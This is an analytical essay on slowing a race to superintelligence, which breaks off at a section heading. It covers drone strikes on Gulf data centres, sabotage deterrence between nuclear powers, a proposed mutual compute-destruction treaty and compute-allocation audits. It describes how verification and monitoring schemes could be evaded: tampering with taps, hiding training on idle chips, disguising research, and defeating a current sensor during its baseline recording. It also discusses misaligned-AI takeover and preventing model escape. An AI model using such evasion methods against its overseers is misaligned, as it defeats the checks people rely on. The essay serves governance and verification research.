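On 1 March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain, Triggers Power Disruption*. Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later that month.

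Cloud companies divide a region into several availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from each other after a fire or a power cut. The first attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because they don't allow for losing several zones at once. More than 109 AWS services failed or slowed down, and the disruption spread to several large UAE banks.

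In early March, AWS warned that recovery would be prolonged (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). At the end of April, it expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On 15 September, six and a half months after the first attack, it said it could not reactivate several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. It was still trying to restore resources at two UAE sites (Pakistan Times, *Amazon Says Drone-Hit Data Centres in UAE and Bahrain Cannot Be Reactivated*). Some customers lost their data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

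These attacks are the best available evidence on how long a bombed data centre stays out of use, and they suggest that six months is an optimistic estimate for rebuilding a badly damaged site. But AWS was deciding whether to repair commercial buildings in a war zone, and a government racing to build superintelligence would probably spend more and work faster. Most of AWS's UAE customers had also resumed work by moving to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. An AI company with copies of its models and spare chips elsewhere could do the same. To stop the company's work, an attacker would have to hit enough sites that the company couldn't continue it elsewhere.

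### Dispersed and buried sites

The attacker would need to hit many sites. Judging by figures from Epoch AI and Stanford, Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, holds only about 7 percent of the world's AI compute and roughly a tenth of America's. Destroying it would slow American research overall by about 7 percent under the 0.7-power rule. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

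An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside one company, and that company might depend on a few large sites. An attack on those sites could damage the most dangerous project much more than the country's AI industry as a whole. The government could respond by giving the company chips from elsewhere, but moving the work would take time.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect developers to adapt. A company could train a model across many smaller data centres, or a government could put the hardware underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury. Protecting a project against every kind of attack would also take years of effort and money, while its competitors could put theirs into research.

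I think this reply is convincing for the next few years but not much longer. Moving an existing data centre underground would take more than a month, but attacks, and even threats, give governments a reason to start building underground. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres after the drone strikes. If other countries build them too, the sites will be hardest to attack just as AI becomes most dangerous.

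Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will agree to leave their AI projects vulnerable, since a well-protected project looks like a bid for dominance. But the United States also has to protect its data centres from terrorists and from countries outside the agreement, and walls built to stop their drones would also help against a Chinese drone attack.

### Red lines and late strikes

A threat works best when the target knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without people. They call this an intelligence recursion.

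Critics object that companies approach this point gradually. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which no single step is large enough to justify an attack. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index fits this pattern because it can rise a little at a time and no government has said what level it would not tolerate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. As an example, they say American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. States could also talk regularly about what worries them, and if that failed, a first mild act of sabotage would show the target that it had gone too far.

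Both sides would know at once that a national blackout was serious, but a small increase in the automation of research is gradual and harder to notice. The ambiguity that makes an attacker cautious about the power grid could therefore encourage an AI company to go a little further each month. Mild sabotage might correct this if the company noticed it and understood it as a warning.

Placing the line at full automation also leaves very little time to act. MIRI considers that point about the last moment when anyone could respond. David Abecassis is concerned that the step from automated research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if inspections made one enforceable.

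Even an intelligence explosion that lasts months may be too short for an escalation ladder. After each act of sabotage, the attacker needs time to see whether it worked and whether the rival is ready to negotiate. If each wait takes two months and the attacker tries three mild measures first, it will not turn to missiles for six months. In a one-year explosion, that might leave time for an effective strike. In a two-month explosion, the attacker would have to start with missiles or give up, and the rival would not get the warnings that were meant to prevent a war.

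Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with the espionage and sabotage states can already carry out, and that inspections can come later. How well this would work depends on how much spies can learn about a rival's progress, which is doubtful for the reasons AI Frontiers gave.

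MIRI would avoid much of the difficulty by drawing the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of chips in large data centres. Outsiders can see a construction site much more easily than they can judge what an AI can do. But this line would block some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and it would turn MAIM from a way of slowing the last stage of a race into something closer to Yudkowsky's moratorium.

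### Attacking a nuclear power

The Gulf strikes hit two countries without nuclear weapons during an ongoing war. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre, or an American strike on one in China, would be an attack by one nuclear power on another's territory. Even hacking could be risky. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that domination by a superintelligent rival was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

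This is essentially the same American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague red lines can deter. If the threat keeps rivals from attacking the power grid, it may also keep them from attacking data centres, which would leave MAIM with no means of enforcement. The two examples are compatible only if a rival can find attacks serious enough to stop an AI project but not to provoke a nuclear response. Covert sabotage might meet both conditions, but the evidence so far suggests that it delays projects without stopping them.

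Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of any race to superintelligence. In their view, states that are frightened enough to attack will do so with or without a doctrine, and an agreed escalation ladder gives them steps to try before war. This is a fair point if states are already that frightened, but Mazarr doubts that they are. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition, in which spreading the technology through the economy matters as much as having the best model. An American doctrine of striking first could persuade them that they had underestimated the danger.

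The comparison with nuclear weapons can also mislead. MAD keeps the peace because a country that strikes first can still be destroyed in return. MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first successfully, so Mazarr says it inverts the logic of MAD. Wildeford and Delaney add that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and its source is clear, whereas a failed training run may not be recognizable as an attack or traceable to an attacker.

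Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD). They say MAIM works by prevention, so it doesn't require retaliation, and a state may fear sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible. They also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, because it would have to hold for only some years, until states could set up a more verifiable system.

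This answers the complaint that MAIM isn't a copy of MAD, but it creates a problem for the escalation ladder, because anonymous sabotage can damage a project but is a poor warning. If an American company's training run fails, its managers may not know whether to blame China, a disgruntled employee or a bug. China can make the warning clear by admitting to the sabotage, but then it loses the protection of anonymity.

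Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of prevention is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to deter them. The countries had many other quarrels, so this doesn't prove that sabotage leads to war, but it is not an encouraging model for two nuclear powers.

### How likely it is, and what RAND would do instead

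Delaney assigns probabilities to the steps of the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the country threatening sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all three steps happen.

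These are one person's judgements, and the second and third are hard to separate because, as Delaney acknowledges, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. He also leaves open whether a 25 percent chance is good news. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who fears a nuclear winter more would rather let the United States race.

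The first of his three estimates depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks that even very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles. Nobody could test such a plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, fear of domination is a much weaker reason to attack. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a false belief about AI's power could still start a war, because leaders act on what they expect AI to do.

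Fearon's argument is less reassuring about a misaligned AI. Nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their cities, but an AI might not care about anything those weapons could destroy.

RAND's researchers would rather make attacks on AI projects pointless than organise them. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would back up the promise with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and defences against sabotage and AI-enabled crime. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry and explicitly does not aim to restrict the pace of progress.

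Their approach seems better than MAIM at preventing a war, but it gives up the delay that makes sabotage attractive. If a country protects its data centres well enough to make an attack hopeless, other countries can't stop its AI project even when they have good reason to think the project has lost control of its AI. The country's own government and companies would then have to cut off the compute.

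## Would it help if two rivals could each destroy the other's compute?

Two rivals could also agree to leave their data centres open to attack, so that either could stop the other's AI project without starting a war. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, sets out a proposal named Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI companies would have fully automated their own research, and use MACD to enforce it. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and their three co-authors recommend Plan A but don't expect governments to follow it.

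Zvi Mowshowitz calls MACD a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But in MAIM as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, states threaten to sabotage whatever they can reach, while MACD would have each country deliberately build its data centres within its rival's reach and give the rival a switch to turn them off.

### Where the chips would go

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) treats this as the easy part, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Those companies would sell only to licensed customers, and both governments would send auditors. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed some of the writing that went into Plan A, so he is not a neutral observer.

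The governments would then look for the chips that customers already own. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. The owners would move them to licensed data centres called whitesites, which both countries could inspect. Companies would keep training models there, below a limit on capability that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when their AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

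Compute would keep growing during the deal. Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the deal broke down, countries might start racing again with ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. So he wants them to be able to destroy whatever has been built since the deal, which would put everyone roughly back where they started.

Forethought describes a plan in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. If one country cheated, the other could bomb its data centres without attacking the territory of a nuclear power and, if the sites were evacuated, without killing anyone. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they regularly received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. Each country would keep as much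 compute as it had before the deal in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach.

### Checking what a data centre is doing

An inspector can count the machines in a whitesite but can't tell by looking whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which program they are running. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that hostile governments could rely on these statements. The signature is only as trustworthy as everyone who designed and made the chip, so China would have to trust that the American government had never pressured Nvidia. Nobody has a good way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden changes.

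Cankaya, who works at MIRI, would instead attach simple monitoring devices to the network cables. His system works in five steps:

1. The devices, called taps, record the data entering and leaving the servers.
2. They compute a hash of each record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered them.
3. The rival receives the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the records.
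4. The rival later picks some of the hashes at random and demands the matching records.
5. The owner feeds these into a sealed computer with no outside connection, which repeats the calculation and reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the job used an approved model.

A cheater doesn't know in advance which records the rival will pick, so the rival can check a small share and still catch a large violation:

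chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(number of forbidden jobs)

If the rival checks one job in a thousand, it has a 10 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 forbidden jobs and a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 5,000. Training a large model takes a huge number of separate calculations, so it would be very hard to hide among permitted jobs, but a single forbidden question to an approved model would be easy to miss.

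Inspectors could also slow training by limiting how fast racks of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates constantly, while a chip that answers questions mostly sends and receives text. If each rack were limited to 10 megabytes a second, an update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. The limit would do little harm to customers, but it would slow training by much less than this figure suggests, because developers know ways to compress updates and send them less often.

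Location checks would help inspectors notice if someone moved a chip. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. This works only for a chip that still answers and holds its original secret key. If the owner reports a chip as broken and hides it, the check can't find it.

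These devices are of little use if the owner can secretly tamper with them. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling, everyone who enters the building and what they touch. Inspectors would check random samples of other parts, such as sensors and seals. He doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that is tamper-proof without such safeguards.

### How much of this exists

Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. He has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the field but also has a stake in it. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures Project itself rates core work on physical inspection, large-scale monitoring and preventing leaks as either not started or not on track. Yet the scenario allows about three years to get from prototypes to worldwide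 enforcement.

Both could be right, because money and urgency might greatly speed up the work. Cankaya designed his system to use components that companies already sell, and wants installation to take weeks or months. But his paper is a working draft in which he asks experts to find mistakes, and nobody has tested the whole system against a hostile government. The cost looks manageable. Kokotajlo estimates a few billion dollars for the first equipment and 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. Cankaya guesses that governments and companies would accept a cost of less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent.

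Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also concludes that workable ways to verify AI agreements exist, and that research now would make later verification cheaper and reduce the security concerns it raises. He sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A mostly avoids that problem because its rules apply to data centres, which stay in one place.

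The "continue" messages seem further off than the monitoring. A tap can be a simple device that each country builds for itself, but China would have to trust that American engineers had left no way around a lock inside an American chip. If Chinese engineers designed the lock, the Americans would worry about what else it did. Cankaya's rule is to distrust any foreign-made chip, even after inspection, which would rule out both locks. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that chips that either side could halt are a long-term goal, and that cruder kill switches might have to do until then. A switch on the data centre's power supply, guarded by the rival, would be easier to check than one inside a chip. In the early years, enforcement would depend mainly on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres.

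### What hidden chips could do

If inspectors find 98.5 percent of the chips, a government that plans to cheat may still have the other 1.5 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with this much compute would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

The 0.7-power rule gives a similar answer. Raising 0.015 to the power 0.7 gives 0.053, so an explosion that would have taken one year with all of a country's compute takes 19 years with 1.5 percent of it. But the answer depends heavily on which project the hidden one is compared with, and an explosion would probably start inside one company with only part of the country's compute. If that company had a quarter, the hidden chips would amount to 6 percent of its stock, and an explosion that would have taken the company one year would take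 the covert project about seven.

The hidden stock would also be large in absolute terms. If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year for three more years, and China still has a tenth of it, 1.5 percent of China's share would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents, eleven times what Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds now.

Finding 98.5 percent of China's chips could be difficult. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's sales records won't show where those chips ended up. If inspectors missed a tenth of the smuggled chips and found everything else, they would miss about 3 percent of China's compute, twice the planned 1.5 percent. Missing those chips matters less as time passes, because old chips make up a smaller share of the total. But if smuggling continued until the deal, 98.5 percent would look optimistic.

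Better algorithms would help a covert project more than better concealment would. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and the project could copy every improvement, it would make up for a 67-fold shortage of chips in just under four years. Plan A makes all AI research public, which makes copying easy, so it proposes that most progress come from additional chips and would ban some new algorithms. Forethought suggests developing algorithms that work well only at large scale, or only on the special hardware in approved data centres, so that a small hidden project would gain little by copying them.

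Gundlach and colleagues found that most past progress depended on scale, which suggests that a covert project couldn't use everything it copied. A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that few breakthroughs have worked on far less compute than the frontier uses. One such breakthrough may still be enough for a covert project. A commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post noted that once very efficient algorithms for superintelligence existed, both governments could run them in secret. Inspecting large data centres would then no longer show whether anyone was cheating.

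Phones and laptops are a smaller loophole. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and no government could enlist that many secretly. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, governments could cap it or require the devices to use chips that can't train AI.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would stay hidden and also win at less than 10 percent in its scenario, and concludes that trying wouldn't be worthwhile. A commenter on its blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because the deal slows the United States even if the hidden project never wins. This objection is a good one, and a small covert project also protects a country against cheating by the other side. The risk of being caught should discourage such a project, but only if the other country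 would really destroy the data centres.

### How a pause makes the next explosion faster

Even if nobody cheats at first, the deal might collapse later. By then the world would have far more compute, while the pause would have held software back. Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" and calculates their effect from the plan's figures. In those figures, compute grows about fivefold a year until the early 2030s, reaching roughly 100 times its starting level by 2033. Growth then slows, but compute still multiplies by roughly another 100 by 2040. The table applies the AI Futures Project's estimate of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute.

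| Deal breaks down in | Compute, compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | A one-year explosion now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | Same | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

The last row is very uncertain. The plan's range for growth after 2034 implies a speed-up in 2040 of about 240 to 1,600 times. Nobody has checked whether the factor of five holds over a 10,000-fold increase. Some steps in research may take a minimum amount of time however many chips are available, so 14 hours is probably too short. But even an explosion lasting a month would leave governments little time to negotiate.

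The overhang also includes software. Companies publish their new algorithms, and the countries in the deal decide which are too dangerous to use. A cheater could start using all the banned algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to set off an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion altogether, the pause would make possible a disaster that might never have happened. Some of the AI Futures Project's own simulations stall for lack of compute.

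Friedman reports that the plan's authors put the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If the risk were the same every year, the chance by 2033 would be 23 percent. Astral Codex Ten mentions two discouraging precedents. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, though it and its predecessor had held for decades. The AI Futures Project knows about the overhang problem, which Forethought's author raised after reading a draft, and proposes MACD to address it.

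### Catching a cheater within hours

Forethought sees three obstacles to MACD, and the first is detecting cheating. In its scenario, a cheating country would tamper with the monitoring, start a secret intelligence explosion, and keep copying its newest models and algorithms to a safe place. Meanwhile it would prepare to defend its own data centres, and to destroy its rival's as soon as the rival noticed. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it were only half over, the cheater would have the best models in the world and a head start in rebuilding.

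Copying the models out of the data centres might be harder than this suggests. Plan A's data centres would have such slow outside connections that sending a model's parameters over the network would take decades, according to Alexander, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures are meant to stop an AI from escaping, but with Chinese inspectors at the perimeter, they would also make it harder for an American government to take the models out. New algorithms would be easier to take, because an engineer could remember the main ideas.

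The cheater might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in the monitoring system. Forethought proposes that every AI in the world refuse such work, but concedes that this is awkward, since the people who maintain the system need AIs to look for the same flaws.

False alarms make fast detection harder. Cankaya expects his system to check millions of jobs a day. If a software bug or cosmic ray caused one in a million checks of honest jobs to fail, there would be a false alarm at least daily. He wants the two countries to agree beforehand on a series of investigations to determine whether a failure was an error or cheating, each requiring more disclosure than the last. This process is sensible for a treaty, but it could take longer than an intelligence explosion with 10,000 times the compute.

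"Continue" messages might solve part of this problem, if the locks worked. A country could withhold them from one suspicious data centre for a few hours while it investigated, then start sending them again. The owner would lose some money, but the data centre would be undamaged. The messages would have to be frequent, because if each one kept a chip running for a day, a 14-hour intelligence explosion could finish after the country had stopped sending them.

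### Destroying the data centres in time

If the cheater has secretly disabled the locks, the rival has to destroy the data centres, and Forethought thinks a delay of days could again be fatal. The cheater might have hacked the rival's military or flown in troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests banning each country's armed forces from going near its own data centres. The bombed Amazon sites in the Gulf show that drones can put a data centre out of use for months, but Iran didn't have to knock out nearly all of a country's compute on the same day, as the rival would.

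A third power would complicate this arrangement further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop Europe by itself. It would have to rely on China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and China might prefer to cheat with Europe.

### Why the cheated side might do nothing

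Forethought worries most that a country would catch the cheater and be able to destroy its compute, but decide not to. Suppose China has found out that the United States cheated. The compute figures below use Forethought's numbers for 2040, when the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. In cold storage, the shares would be 80 and 8 percent. The speeds below come from the 0.7-power rule.

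| | China destroys the compute | China joins the race |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Both countries lose almost all | Both countries keep them |
| American compute compared with Chinese | 10 times | 1.75 times |
| American research speed compared with Chinese | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| The new American models and algorithms | The US keeps what it has copied out | The US keeps them all |
| Intelligence explosion | Much slower | Extremely fast |

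If China destroyed the compute, it would lose its own data centres and fall further behind in the race. It would gain only a slower intelligence explosion, with a better chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. It will do this only if its leaders are convinced at the time that the AI is more dangerous than an American victory.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because the violation it prevents is itself the first attack. Russia holds back its missiles because it expects the United States to retaliate. In MACD, the violation is a computation, and the first attack is the punishment for it. If the United States cheated, China would hesitate to bomb the American data centres because it would expect the United States to bomb the Chinese ones, so fear of retaliation would protect the cheater.

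The table also implies that MACD would deter China better than it would deter the United States. If China cheated, destroying everyone's compute would raise the American advantage from 1.75 times to ten times. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to carry out the threat, and might be tempted to invent an excuse to do so. China would have no such reason or temptation.

Enforcement would do more damage every year. A cheater with working chip factories could quickly replace its chips, so the rival would have to destroy the factories too. By the late 2030s robots could rebuild the factories, so the rival would also have to destroy the robots. Plan A would keep all of these in special zones that the rival could destroy, and Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would wipe out most of the physical economy. Suppose this did 40 units of harm and an AI takeover would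 do 100. Enforcement would be worth it only if it cut the chance of a takeover by more than 40 percentage points. Forethought also notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far more pressure against bombing most of the economy.

One possible fix, which Forethought raises, is for AI systems to bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. Taking the decision away from people would make the threat credible, but with a false alarm every day, a bug could also lead the systems to destroy the economy. People would need an AI they could trust with that power years before Plan A expects alignment research to produce one.

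Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall but leans towards pausing hardware growth instead, partly because nobody would then have to destroy valuable hardware to restore safety.

### Who decides, and who lives next to the target

Plan A says much more about how countries would enforce the rules than about how they would agree on them. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by raw power.

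One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thought that public research and MACD would improve on the present situation even if countries had to handle each dispute without a set procedure. That may be true, but a government would probably want to know how disputes would be resolved before giving its main rival the power to shut down its economy.

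The critic replied that a country might also use this power for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying everyone's compute. China might in turn fear an unstable American president. Radar can show both sides that nuclear missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. That disagreement would make it easier to use the threat dishonestly, and harder for an honest government to convince others that it had to act.

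Friedman argues that inspections can't make a deal acceptable if one side dislikes what it gets. Plan A gives China time and access to American research, which might persuade Beijing to sign but lead Washington to refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would regard it as containment. Forethought also worries that if the deal broke down without MACD, China would be much stronger than it is today. Supporters reply that China has reason to accept because it is losing the race, and that the American president in the scenario has seen enough dangerous AI to want a way out. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether a confident China would feel it was losing.

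The host countries, Canada and Mongolia, would get investment and jobs, but also buildings that a neighbouring great power had permission to bomb. They would control the land and perhaps the electricity, and could ask a high price for both. Friedman adds that a country that fears losing its exposed data centres has a reason to strike or seize its rival's first, especially during a false alarm. He also thinks the system shouldn't be called trustless, because both sides must still trust the declarations of how much compute exists, the inspectors and whoever judges the evidence. Good equipment can detect something odd in a data centre, but people still have to report it honestly and act on it.

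Other critics worry about privacy. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that taps could let governments read almost everything people ask an AI, when most of the economy runs on AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that the rules resemble American controls on addictive medicines, which are a nuisance for factories and pharmacies but haven't created a police state. He admits that banning new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. Cankaya's design would partly address the privacy concern, because a foreign inspector would receive only hashes and the agreed results, but it wouldn't stop a government from demanding the full records from companies in its own country.

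Friedman would begin with narrower steps, such as limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, crisis hotlines and concessions that either side could reverse. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan's authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like Plan A happening, while Friedman gives their range as 3 to 15 percent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects that slowing the American companies would also slow the Chinese ones, because much of China's progress builds on American progress.

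## Can a company's research compute be capped?

A government can slow AI research at companies on its own territory, without missiles or a treaty, by ordering them to use less of their compute for research and sending in auditors. Larsen and Dean published a detailed plan for this in November 2026. Under the plan, a company would keep all its chips and continue serving its customers, but most of the chips now used to make AI more capable would move to other work.

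In their example budget, the share of compute that contributes to more capable AI falls from 66 to 20 percent. This share includes both capability research and serving customers whose conversations the company later trains on. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, while misuse screening and other research, such as safety work, each rise from 4 to 11 percent.

A cap on research compute is easy to write, but outsiders also have to know whether a company is obeying it. To check this, Larsen and Dean propose Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure (VCAD), an audited statement of what a company uses its compute for.

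### From a job log to a published figure

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the entry lists the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It also links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started, so an auditor can trace a long chain of automated work back to its origin. For a customer's job, the entry lists the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of it is used for training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it. Auditors can't read those unrecorded conversations, but they can count the chips used for them.

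The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, and AI classifiers and people sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean define capability research broadly to include preparing training data and any job that makes AI more capable, even if the job also makes AI safer. The company also estimates how many chips were idle, because they were spares, had broken down or had just arrived.

The company then publishes, perhaps every two weeks, the share of compute that went to each use, its method, its estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has not counted as capability research, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. If the example company used 1 percent of its compute for capability research disguised as safety research, the disguised work would make up one eleventh of that category, and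 the chance that at least one of the 30 picks landed on it would be 94 percent. But somebody would still have to recognise the disguised project from the company's own description.

Larsen and Dean want companies to face serious consequences for false statements. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's AI law, SB 53, requires, and later move it to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives and boards would then do much of the checking themselves, to make sure they weren't signing a false statement.

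Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no compute it can't see. Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI needs both checks, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company that has agreed not to use its newest model for research could break that promise on unmonitored chips.

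### Ways around the audit

Larsen and Dean don't think these four steps would be enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap gives a company a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without telling them. Larsen and Dean worry in particular that a company might do research on computers outside the audited stock, or label capability research as something else. Either could happen without a deliberate lie, since a team that needs compute will tend to describe its own work generously. Larsen and Dean would therefore make the company state explicitly that it does neither.

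Lifland points out that a company could get around a cap by having its own public models, or a competitor's, do research as if for a customer and then using the results internally. This loophole is especially awkward because the chips would be counted as serving customers, the category that the reallocation is supposed to expand.

A company could also hide research on chips that are supposed to be idle. Idle chips make up 7 percent of the example company's compute, so under a 15 percent cap, secretly using them could increase its research compute by almost half.

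In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to catch this from outside. Kimpson measured the current flowing into a chip with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A program learned to recognize permitted work from only the idling and inference recordings. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between training and permitted inference, the program caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

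This is impressive for a sensor that needs no access to the company's software, but the result comes from a laboratory test. The program gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need some way to combine the readings. Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the method by secretly training during the initial recording, because the program then accepted training as normal. A lot of capability research is also inference, such as running coding agents for the company's own staff, and a sensor that can distinguish training from inference may not show whom the inference is for.

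Larsen and Dean think that, with additional safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. The harm this would do depends on whether the error is a percentage of all the company's compute or only of its research compute. If the company could hide 6 percent of all its compute, a 15 percent cap would in effect be a 21 percent cap. If it could hide only 6 percent of its research compute, the cap would in effect be about 16 percent, which hardly matters.

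### Does a 15 percent cap buy a year?

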